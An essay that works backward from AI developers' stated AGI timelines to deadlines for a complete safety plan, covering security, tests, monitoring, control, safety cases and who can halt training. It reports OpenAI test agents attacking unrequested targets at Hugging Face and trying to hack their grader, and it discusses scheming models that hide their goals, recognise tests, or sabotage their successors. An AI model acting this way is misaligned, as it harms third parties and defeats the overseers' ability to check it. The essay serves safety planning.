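# Working backward from AI developers' stated AGI timelines to deadlines for a safety plan

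## What it means to work backward from a developer's own forecast

Backcasting is planning that starts from a future state or date and works backward to what people must do, and by when. Planners have used it mostly for energy and environmental policy. It applies to artificial intelligence (AI) because several companies that build the most capable systems have said publicly when they expect AI to be able to match or replace top human researchers. That level is near what many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI). A stated timeline is a public forecast or target date of this kind. If the safety measures for that level of AI take years to build, the stated timeline implies a date by which someone must start building them.

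The argument goes like this:

1. A developer says that event E may come by date D.
2. Certain safety measures, M, have to be working before E.
3. Putting M in place takes a length of time L.
4. So work on M had to start by D minus L.
5. If that date has passed and nobody has begun the work, the plan is overdue by the developer's own beliefs.

E is the target event, the capability or act that the safety measures must be in place before, such as an AI system automating AI research. L is the lead time, the time from starting a piece of work to having it in place and working. The latest start date is D minus L. A complete safety plan covers every measure that must be in place before E, with owners, resources, dates and a rule for what happens if a measure is not ready. Each measure has its own lead time, and the whole plan is overdue if even one necessary measure has missed its latest start date.

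The developer supplies D. It often supplies some of M too, by publishing the safeguards it intends to have. L comes from the record of how long similar work has taken, and a developer can dispute that record without abandoning its forecast. It can also reply that AI will shorten the work, or that it will hold E back until the measures are ready.

The word "may" in the first premise covers even outcomes that a company considers unlikely. A company that puts a 20 percent chance on E by D thinks E may come by then, but probably won't. Whether a 20 percent chance is worth preparing for depends on how bad it would be if E arrived and no one was prepared. People insure their houses against fires, which are far less likely, because the loss would be so large.

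### Backcasting, from desired futures to feared ones

The term "backcasting" comes from energy policy. According to *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014), the Canadian researcher John B. Robinson coined "energy backcasting" in 1982 and credited the "backwards-looking analysis" that Amory Lovins had used in the 1970s to study alternatives to conventional energy supply. *Energy backcasting* (Robinson, 1982) proposed setting policy goals first and then working out how to meet them. Robinson wanted to know how to reach a desirable future, whether or not it was likely, while a conventional forecaster tries to identify the likely one.

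Robinson developed the method further in *Futures under glass* (1990), with changes 20 to 100 years ahead in mind. His procedure had six steps: determine the objectives, specify goals and constraints, describe the present system, specify the outside variables, work through scenarios, and analyse their impacts.

Damsø and colleagues used a later variant of backcasting on Zealand, a Danish region of 17 municipalities. They first set the end state, in which the region would run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. Then they mapped the present. Energy demand was 96 petajoules in 2008 and would reach 187 by 2050 without intervention. Savings and efficiency could cut the 2050 figure to 75, and local renewable sources could provide about 129. The goal was out of reach with demand at 187 but looked feasible at 75, so the region could not meet it without the savings. Backcasting is meant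 to turn a distant goal into a list of things, like these savings, that have to happen on the way.

People less often count back from a date they fear, but there are precedents. Kok et al. (2011) observe that backcasting scenarios tend to be either optimistic and preferable or pessimistic and disagreeable. *Designing backcasting scenarios for resilient energy futures* (2017) describes three ways a Japanese community's energy system could collapse by 2030 and derives policies for avoiding them. The researchers held four expert workshops and used fault tree analysis, an engineering technique that starts with a failure and traces its possible causes.

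The change of endpoint affects what happens if the work runs late. Zealand's planners set their own target, and had they missed the date, the region would have burned oil for a few more years but could still have reached its goal. A feared event comes whether or not the measures are ready, and a measure that starts working a year late does nothing about that year's harm. The planner also has a different aim, to have M working on the day E arrives rather than to reach E. AI adds a complication that floods and frosts don't have, because the company forecasting the event is also trying to bring it about and so has some power to move the date.

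Some specialists would object to calling this backcasting. In *Consolidating backcasting*, Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) accept that the endpoint may be undesirable, but they argue that backcasting does not overlap at all with predictive scenarios, because prediction relies on some stability in the system and backcasting is for goals that require the system to change. They know that some people use the word for the backward-looking step alone, but they think it should mean more. By their standard, counting back from a company's forecast uses only one step of backcasting. The objection is fair as a point about terminology, but it doesn't change how the deadlines are calculated.

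### The latest start date

The subtraction comes from construction. *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) recounts how the chemical company DuPont assigned its scheduling problem to Morgan Walker, an engineer, in December 1956. Walker took it to James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand Univac, and the development took 27 months. They first tested the method on a small mixing and packaging plant, dividing the project into 61 jobs and using arrows to show which jobs had to come before others. One of the reactors was too large for the opening on the second floor, so they scheduled the roof to go on after the reactor was in. Kelley and Walker write that almost everyone at DuPont agreed planners should settle such questions at the start, but planners seldom did so until the new method forced them to.

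Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, sharply distinguished planning, which means stating the jobs and their required order, from scheduling, which means putting them on a calendar. To find when a job must start, the scheduler subtracts its duration from the latest time it can finish without delaying the project. FDOT's *Scheduling Basics* (2021), a guide from Florida's transport department, still defines a late start as the late finish minus the duration. Kelley and Walker thought the figure useful because the people responsible for a job could use it to tell "when to start worrying about a slippage".

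Suppose a homeowner whose boiler has died expects the first hard frost by 1 November. The frost is the target event. A supplier needs 60 days to deliver a new boiler, and a fitter then needs 10 days to install it. A plumber also has to insulate the outside pipes, which takes 5 days and can happen at any point. The fitter has to start by 22 October, 10 days before the frost, and the homeowner has to order the boiler by 23 August, 60 days before that. Delivery followed by installation is the critical path, the longest chain of jobs that depend on one another, and its lead time is 70 days.

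Slack, which project managers often call float, is the time between today and the latest start date. On 1 August the boiler has 22 days of slack and the pipes have 87. If the homeowner has still not ordered the boiler by 6 September, its slack is minus 14 days, and hurrying the plumber won't help. If the homeowner ordered it on 23 August, then 14 days of the 70-day lead time have passed by 6 September and 56 remain.

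In the 1959 formulas, the completion date is never earlier than the project can meet, so negative slack does not come up. It appears when somebody imposes a date from outside. Oracle's *Negative Float*, a help page for scheduling software, explains that it can arise when a constraint leaves less time than the critical path needs. A forecast of E is such a constraint. But GAO's *Common Barriers to Valid Float*, from the audit office of the US Congress, warns that a very large negative figure, such as minus 300 days, most likely means that the schedule has missing links or an unrealistic order of work. Anyone who calculates that an AI safety plan is two years late should therefore first check the list of jobs for mistakes. Two jobs might be able to run side by side, or one might not be necessary before E.

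Research is harder to schedule than building work. Kelley and Walker tried treating the duration of each job as a probability distribution. This was workable when they calculated forward from the start of the project, but calculating backward did not give them a sensible measure of which jobs were critical, partly because the project's start then also became a random variable. They concluded that a proper definition of a critical job would need some notion of risk. Much AI safety work is research, so a single latest start date for it is an approximation, and the right date depends on how large a chance of finishing late the planner will accept.

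### Written, funded, in place

The boiler example left out two jobs. Before ordering anything, the homeowner has to spend a week planning which model to buy and who does what, then wait two weeks for a loan. Kelley and Walker held that if a job cannot begin until someone authorizes the funds, the authorization is also a job and belongs in the diagram. With both jobs added, the homeowner needs the plan written by 9 August, the money in hand by 23 August and the heating working by 1 November. This reduces the slack on 1 August from 22 days to one.

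An AI developer faces the same three deadlines:

- **Plan written.** Somebody has set down the measures, their order, their owners and their dates.
- **Plan staffed and funded.** The people, the money and the computing power are committed.
- **Measures in place.** The safeguards work, and somebody has checked that they do.

The written plan is due first, because nobody can hire for or fund work that hasn't been described. The staff and money must then be in place before the measures can start.

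People on both sides of the argument confuse these deadlines. A developer that publishes a safety document two years before E may have met the first deadline but already missed the second. A critic who points out that a safeguard does not exist today has not yet shown that it is late, because a safeguard that takes six months to build is still on time if E is two years away. Whether a plan is late depends on how much work remains and how much time is left to do it, so it can be too late to finish the work even when E still looks far away.

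### A criticism that borrows its premises

Working backward from a developer's own forecast is a form of internal criticism. It takes its central premise from the developer and shows that the developer's conduct does not fit it. The critic does not have to share the forecast, so someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away can make the argument as well as someone who expects it next year. Similarly, a neighbour who expects a mild winter can still tell the homeowner on 6 September that the boiler order is late, because the homeowner expects a frost.

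The homeowner has several honest replies. He can pay for faster delivery, change the forecast, show that an electric heater will do, or arrange to stay with relatives until the fitter has finished. But he can't claim to be on schedule if he keeps the forecast, accepts the delivery time and orders nothing. A developer is in much the same position, and each of its possible replies commits it to something outsiders can check.

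This kind of argument cannot show that E will come by D, or that anyone is in danger. If the forecast is wrong, a plan that was overdue by the developer's beliefs may still, by luck, be ready in time. The argument also applies only to developers who give a date, so the more candid firms face criticism that silent firms avoid, even though the silent firms' systems may be no safer.

People within a company may also have different forecasts. A chief executive may name a year in an interview while the staff who plan the safety work rely on a later one. The company could then answer that the public date was never its working assumption. That would be a valid answer, but it would hurt the company's credibility with investors and governments, who also heard the public date.

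### The three-year post

People in AI safety were reasoning backward from AGI dates before anyone applied the method to the companies' own forecasts. An early example is *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a forum post from December 2024. Its author's median date for AGI at the time was the end of 2027, with AGI defined as a system able to do 95 percent of the remote work that existed in 2022. The author had run several small workshops on short timelines and drew on the thoughts of about 50 participants. The post assumes the date without defending it and discusses what follows from it.

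The argument centres on a list of prerequisites for human survival that the author considered unmet at the time. AI companies had no sensible plan for handing research over to AI agents. They had not said publicly which safety problems they would assign to those agents or how much computing power the work would get, and their commitments on high-level security were vague. The science of telling whether a handover is safe, which the field calls control, was very underdeveloped. The list also includes security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model, a way for countries to get through the resulting tensions without nuclear war, and a ready-made plan in case the US government took over the companies. The author advised readers to plan year by year, asking what they would have done by the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027, and to ignore anything that did not have to happen before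 AGI.

The choice of target event can matter as much as the choice of date. The scenario's author expected humans to do most of the work at AI companies through 2026 and AI agents to do most of it from 2027, with AGI at the end of that year. Safe ways of delegating research therefore had to exist by about the end of 2026. Counting back from AGI itself would have set that deadline a year too late.

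*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* gives no lead times, so it supplies roughly the first two premises of the argument but not the third. A reader could see that state-proof security was missing but could not tell when work on it had to begin. In February 2026 the author moved the median two years later, to the end of 2029, explaining that the predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish, and said that the recommendations still stood. Under the first date, a job with a three-year lead time had no slack at the end of 2024. Under the second, it could start as late as the end of 2026, more than ten months after the author made the change.

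The date was also the author's own, so an AI company could dismiss the whole list by disputing the date. It would be harder for a company to dismiss a list based on a date it had published itself.

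## Which dates developers have given, and for what

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given dates ranging from late 2026 to 2030 for AI that could do the work of top researchers, or something close to it. The dates are hard to compare because the developers describe different events and differ in how sure they sound.

### The statements

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has named the nearest dates. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company uses this term for a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in the first half of 2026, called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". These laws describe the steady gains that come from training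 with more computing power. In May 2026 the company added to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, its published list of safety goals, that powerful AI may come within one to two years. The two 2026 statements suggest a date roughly between mid-2027 and mid-2028, at least a few months later than the one Anthropic gave the White House.

The Roadmap also calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that Anthropic's systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The statement covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

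In the autumn, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. In November, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it could "imminently" reach a level of AI-driven acceleration defined in its safety policy, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026).

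OpenAI set a target of building an AI "research intern", a system that does research tasks under human direction, by September 2026. That month, it said it had met the target. Its next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A 2025 Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety called it plausible that powerful AI systems would arrive by 2030. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory, said AGI was two to three years away. He had put it at five to ten years away in December 2025 and at around 2030 or sooner in May 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) warns that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Hassabis also no longer runs the laboratory from day to day. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê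 IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes him as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chair of DeepMind's board, after a change of role announced in August.

Some statements give no date. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote in a personal capacity that the leading laboratories are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. His comment accompanies *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. "Very close" is too vague to set a deadline from, but the statement shows that the belief is not confined to a few chief executives.

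The dated statements are below, with calendar dates worked out wherever the speaker gave a number of months or years.

| Speaker | Made in | Event | Date or range | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei at Davos, via Free Press Journal | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two to three years (January 2027 to January 2028) | Projects |
| Anthropic, to the White House | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Expects |
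| Anthropic, Roadmap update | May 2026 | Powerful AI | One to two years (May 2027 to May 2028) | May |
| Amodei, policy essay | First half of 2026 | Powerful AI | A year or two (roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028) | Likely, if scaling laws hold |
| Anthropic, Roadmap | Version of October 2026 | AI automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams | As soon as early 2027 | Plausible |
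| Amodei, September essay | September 2026 | Misaligned agent swarm able to take over the internet | 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) | Worry that it could |
| Anthropic, share filing, via Infobae | November 2026 | AI-driven acceleration as defined in its safety policy | Imminently | Could |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | AI research intern | September 2026 | Target, declared met |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target |
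| Google DeepMind, safety paper | 2025 | Powerful AI systems | By 2030 | Plausible |
| Hassabis, via Tom's Guide | October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years (October 2028 to October 2029) | Expects |

Anthropic's dates for powerful AI have moved slightly later, while Hassabis's have moved much earlier. If his December 2025 figure is right, the latest date in his range was then December 2035, and ten months later it was October 2029. Their dates now differ by about a year, although they refer to different things. Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Exame reports a version with 1901 as the cutoff and Einstein's discoveries of 1905 as the goal. A system could easily fail either test and still do most of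 the daily work of an AI laboratory.

### From a statement to a usable date

To count back from one of these statements, readers first have to decide what the event is, what kind of date the speaker has given and how probable the speaker thinks the event is. The Roadmap's sentence about early 2027 is a good example because Anthropic wrote it for planning.

Anthropic says its systems might fully automate the work of top research teams or might dramatically accelerate it. A cautious planner uses acceleration, which requires less capability and will probably come first. Of the fields Anthropic lists, AI research matters most here, because faster AI research makes every later capability arrive sooner. The event to plan for is therefore AI that dramatically accelerates a top team's AI research.

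It is unclear how much acceleration counts as dramatic, and on a loose reading the event may already have happened. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. But in November Anthropic still based its warning of dramatic acceleration on future models, not current ones, so by its own account the event was close but had not yet happened.

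A stated date could be an earliest, median or target date. An earliest date, marked by the phrase "as soon as", is the first at which the speaker considers the event a serious possibility. A median date is one the speaker thinks the event is equally likely to happen before or after. A target date is when the speaker is trying to make the event happen. If "early 2027" means the first quarter, the date is 31 March 2027.

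Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, counted from October 2026, gives a range of October 2028 to October 2029. Tom's Guide used only the early end in its headline, which says AGI could arrive "by 2028", and a reader could easily take that for his central estimate.

The probability is the hardest part to estimate because Anthropic doesn't give one. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' standard for words that express probability, sets "likely" at 55 to 80 percent but has no figure for "plausible". Anthropic says it expects to have accomplished most of the Roadmap's goals by the time this capability may exist, which would be odd if it thought the chance was 1 percent. If it thought the event more likely than not, it would presumably have said so, as Amodei did about powerful AI. A range of 10 to 50 percent by 31 March 2027 seems fair, but this is a reader's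 estimate, not Anthropic's, and 5 to 30 percent would also be easy to defend.

Amodei's essay supplies a later point on the same curve. He called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two, so by about mid-2028. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that they hold. Multiplying that by 55 to 80 percent gives 44 to 64 percent. Any system that qualifies as powerful AI could also accelerate a research team, so the Roadmap's event should be at least as probable by mid-2028 as powerful AI is. Anthropic's statements therefore yield two usable dates:

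- **31 March 2027**, the earliest date, with a chance of 10 to 50 percent that the event has happened by then.
- **Mid-2028**, roughly the median, with a chance of about half or somewhat more.

Which date to plan for depends on what happens if the safeguards are late. A company could reasonably plan for the median date if it would lose only some revenue, but it has to take the earliest date seriously if being late could mean losing control of its systems.

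OpenAI's target is harder to convert into a probability. A company can set a target it expects to miss, to make its staff hurry, or one it is almost sure to meet. OpenAI said it had met its intern target in the month it had set, which is some reason to believe its March 2028 target for the automated researcher, although OpenAI judged the result itself. Even odds of meeting the 2028 target would be a reasonable guess. Unlike a forecast, a target shows outsiders that the company is spending money to make the event happen by the stated date.

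### Events before public release

For several of the worst dangers, safety measures need to be ready before a company releases a model.

Security against theft has to be in place before a model exists. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. A thief can copy them as soon as training ends, or take a less finished version earlier.

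Developers also use their models long before customers do. Infobae reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that each engineer was adding, on average, over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but they show how much access the models have. With that access, a model could sabotage its successor or make a mistake that nobody catches, even if the developer never sells the model.

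When AI runs the research itself, all of it happens inside the company, so outsiders may not see it, and the company could notice late too. Anthropic warned investors that it receives the data it uses to judge the pace of its own progress with a delay, so it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it had happened.

In one public example of harm before release, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, while OpenAI was still testing the agents. According to Amodei, they attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and they tried to hack the system that graded them. The economic damage was minimal. He fears that a more capable swarm with as little restraint could hijack enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

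His essay appeared on 12 September 2026, so his range of six to twelve months runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. The early end falls within the first quarter that the Roadmap names. The event he describes requires much less than AGI. The agents would have to be good at breaking into computers and working together, but they would not need to do original science, and nobody would have to release them. A developer that shares his worry should therefore be able to contain and monitor its agents by March 2027, even if it thinks AGI is ten years off. His wording is tentative ("it's my worry that" such a swarm "could be" capable of this), so it is best to treat March 2027 as an earliest date with no firm probability.

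Hassabis has drawn a similar distinction, perhaps unintentionally. Free Press Journal cites a report that he warned a Dublin summit in October of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless companies and governments raise their safety standards. The incident would then come at or before the start of the range of dates he has given for AGI.

A safety plan needs more than one target event. Protection against theft must be in place before a developer trains a dangerous model, and containment must be in place before its staff let the model run with access to tools. The automation of AI research is the most useful target event for the plan as a whole, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both given dates for something close to it, and because people may have much less time to finish the remaining work once AI is doing the research.

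### Marketing or belief

A sceptic may reply that all of this is advertising, because developers need enormous sums and investors will pay more for a company that is about to automate research than for one that sells office software. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic and some existing shareholders were offering up to $64.4 billion of shares in November, and that business partners were to put in another $26 billion. At the top of the price range, the company would be worth about $1.02 trillion, although it had an operating loss in its latest quarter. Developers also want things from governments. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

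The sceptic may well be right about the motives, but the argument is conditional. If Anthropic believes its date of early 2027, it needs a plan that is ready by then. If it doesn't, it has misled the public about a matter that it says bears on international security, and governments should stop relying on its forecasts. A sceptic who thinks the dates are advertising still has no reason to fear 2027 because of them.

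Developers are also less likely to have invented their forecasts than to have exaggerated them. If they double their real probabilities when they speak in public, the range for the Roadmap's event falls by half, to 5 to 25 percent by 31 March 2027. The earliest date would not change, and a 5 percent chance that AI takes over AI research before anyone is ready would still justify a plan. To dismiss the date as irrelevant, the sceptic has to claim that developers privately think the chance is close to zero.

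Their behaviour gives some evidence against that. Companies seldom ask for legal limits on the product they are selling, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI. He also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and a limit that binds every company puts each of them at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone would.

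Spending is harder to fake than a stated timeline. Observer puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic clearly expects huge demand for AI, but much of the spending extends as late as 2045, and a company that expected AGI in 2035 might have signed the same contracts.

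The best check so far comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which Anthropic allowed to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. The acceleration that Anthropic's leaders describe is therefore real, at least in part, but METR's findings don't show that early 2027 is the right date. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

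### What Anthropic told its investors

A speaker risks little by giving a wrong forecast in an interview. A company can risk much more by giving one in a registration statement, the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement just because it proves wrong, but that a company can be liable if it did not hold the opinion it gave, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis that investors needed. Readers who doubt a developer's sincerity should therefore give more weight to a forecast in a registration statement than to one in an interview.

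Anthropic publicly filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, but gave no year for its broad claims about the future. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) quotes its belief that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", which could mean 2028 or 2040. In more specific warnings, Anthropic told investors that its safety work might finish too late, again without giving dates. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes the company as saying that using AI in its own research may make capabilities "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the filing also raises the possibility of progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard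 new models".

An amendment on 2 November came closer to giving a date. Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that it could imminently meet the definition of dramatically accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for managing the risks of more capable models. "Imminently" is hard to read as meaning as late as 2029. In the same document, the company distinguished acceleration from full automation, saying it did not foresee being able to safely let Claude design and build successive models entirely on its own, without meaningful human oversight, if and when that became technically possible.

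There are good reasons not to give this too much weight. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk but hardly ever for listing one that never happens, so its lawyers have every reason to list them all. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's took up 93 of 335 pages, while that of SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, took up 38 of more than 250. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, also says that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus and that its contents may still change.

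The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues instead that the filing plays down the danger to make Anthropic look like a normal company. He also thinks recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. If he is right, Anthropic can't tell its critics that recursive self-improvement is a remote possibility, because it has asked shareholders to pay for it.

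Anthropic attributed the sentence about imminent acceleration to its own internal estimates, which also makes it harder for the company to say that its staff plan for a later date than its chief executive gives in public.

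## What a complete safety plan must contain

A planner can find the parts of a safety plan by asking what must be true when a developer discovers that its newest model can dramatically speed up the work of its best AI researchers, and what each of those things depends on. Anthropic has called such a model plausible as soon as early 2027.

### The morning of the event

The developer must be the only one who has the model. Anyone who copies the weights can strip out the safety training and run the model unmonitored, and the rest of the plan doesn't apply to that copy. A model that copies itself to outside computers causes the same problem. The usual scale for this kind of security comes from RAND, a US research institute. The fifth and highest level means withstanding the top-priority hacking operations of the most capable states. Reaching a high level requires special hardware, secure buildings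 and vetted staff, but it depends little on the rest of the plan, so the work can start at once. Security must also cover employees, because someone who can run a large training job unnoticed can change the model after testing is finished.

Training must make the model behave as the developer wants, even when the evidence available to the model suggests that nobody is watching. This depends on a written description of that behaviour and, even more, on tests. One worry is scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, observes that punishing a model every time it schemes may make it scheme less or hide its scheming better. Without good tests, the developer can't tell which has happened.

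The tests only work if the model doesn't recognise them, since a model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. They also work much better if researchers can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. That depends on choices the developer makes much earlier, when it designs the model and decides what to reward.

No set of tests will catch everything, so the developer also has to watch what the model does once staff start using it. In practice, developers use monitors, which are smaller models or simple detectors that flag suspicious reasoning and actions. Monitors depend on the model's chain of thought, on test cases that show whether the alarms go off at the right moments, and on people who will respond when they do. If nobody can read the model's reasoning, the developer has to rely mainly on control, which in the strict sense used by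 Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, means assuming that the model is scheming and limiting the damage it could do.

Somebody then has to assemble the evidence into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper proposed two kinds for AI. An inability case is an argument that the model isn't capable of the harm, and a control case is an argument that the developer would catch the model trying to cause it. By the time of the event, the developer mostly can't make an inability case, because the model can now do the research. The safety case therefore depends on everything described so far. It also needs a stated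 limit on acceptable risk and a reviewer who can reject it without fearing for their job.

Rejecting a safety case achieves little unless a named person can then stop the training run or switch the model off. That person needs to see the safety case before the decision and know in advance what evidence would require a stop. Companies are often vague about this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt deployment independently of the executives. It also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal reviewers.

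The developer pays nearly all of these people, so the plan also needs outside oversight. Overseers need access to the models and records, enough expertise to understand them, and some power to act on what they find. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares companies' policies, found three in which companies said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. Anthropic has gone further by giving METR access, but METR cannot order the company to stop.

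The plan must also specify what the developer will do if one of these parts is missing, such as holding the model back, running it with fewer permissions, or going ahead and telling the public why. This rule will work only if someone has the power to apply it and the company keeps to it when a rival is ahead. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do.

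### What has to wait for what

The tests are on the critical path. The developer must decide what behaviour it wants, build tests for that behaviour, train the model, run the tests and use the results to set up the monitors. Then somebody can write the safety case, an independent reader can judge it, and the decision-maker can act on that judgement. Security work can happen in parallel with these steps, but security must be ready before training ends. Outside overseers become involved at the safety case, though they need access and expertise well before then.

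A developer could name the decision-maker and write the rule for missing parts this month. It should do both early, because people who write the rule after a failed test will be under pressure to approve the model.

More parts of the plan depend on the tests than on anything else, so a developer that puts off the tests also delays the training, the monitors and the safety case, even if its security is good. Hobbhahn guesses that building the tests for monitoring and control takes at least as much work as devising the monitoring and control themselves.

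The plan also contains a circular dependency, which an ordinary schedule can't include. Training depends on tests that researchers can't finish until they have a model to try them on. Developers work around this by practising on existing models and repeating the tests on each new one. The practice is more useful the more closely the old model resembles the new one, but they differ most when capabilities jump, which is also when the tests matter most.

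### Plans written for short timelines

Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models. In January 2025 he imagined an AI company telling him that it fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out his plan, but would not accept a delay of more than three months. In his post he tried to give that company the best available plan, which he thought was far from sufficient. He compared it to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, without getting to seatbelts or airbags.

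He expected catastrophe by default unless two conditions held. The company must reach at least RAND's fourth security level by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research, say tenfold, must also not be scheming successfully, because the company will rely on that AI to make its successors safe.

The rest of the plan has two layers. The first, which he considered essential, consists of readable chains of thought, detailed monitoring, control, a much better understanding of scheming, tests, and security. He wanted every company to have a full team for the monitors alone, and suggested searching 100 million real model responses for signs of scheming. The second layer consists of better alignment training, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), openness about plans, and a safety-first culture.

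Hobbhahn ranked training a model to behave below catching it when it misbehaves because he assumed that two or three years would bring no breakthroughs in alignment, so a company would have to make the most of the tools it has. The 2026 index objects to the industry's reliance on similar methods because "detection is not prevention". Both positions are reasonable. A company with two years left may have nothing better than detection, but a plan that relies on it must specify what the company will do if it catches a model scheming and doesn't know how to fix it.

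Of the parts above, Hobbhahn's plan covers security, tests and monitoring well but is thin on who decides. He wanted leaders to agree on the evidence that would make them pause, but he didn't say who would judge it. Outside experts would read and criticise the plan but couldn't block it. A commenter pointed out that he assumes governments won't react in time. A plan centred on government would look quite different, with demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior officials, and arrangements for what the trailing companies should do if one company gets far ahead. Hobbhahn also admitted that parts of his plan don't fit together. To keep the AI's reasoning readable, he wanted companies to accept up to double the running cost in ordinary uses and up to five times in high-stakes ones, but a company that won't wait more than three months might not pay that either.

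Hobbhahn had considered earlier lists, including a checklist that Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published in 2024. Bowman set out what a developer in Anthropic's position would have to achieve before AI can do most of the safety research, while AI is doing it, and afterwards. His checklist therefore goes further than Hobbhahn's plan, which stops at the first AI that can take over the research. Hobbhahn thought the checklist was inadequate given the stakes, though he didn't think Bowman had intended it as a full plan.

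Josh Clymer, who had commented on Hobbhahn's draft, published a plan for a fictional developer called Magma later that January. Until AI noticeably accelerates its research, Magma keeps scaling up its models and spends most of its safety effort on preparation, which means warning others of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research and building extreme security. Clymer says more than Hobbhahn about how a company's priorities should change as its AI improves. But because Magma is fictional, the plan doesn't assign the work to specific staff or set deadlines.

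### OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

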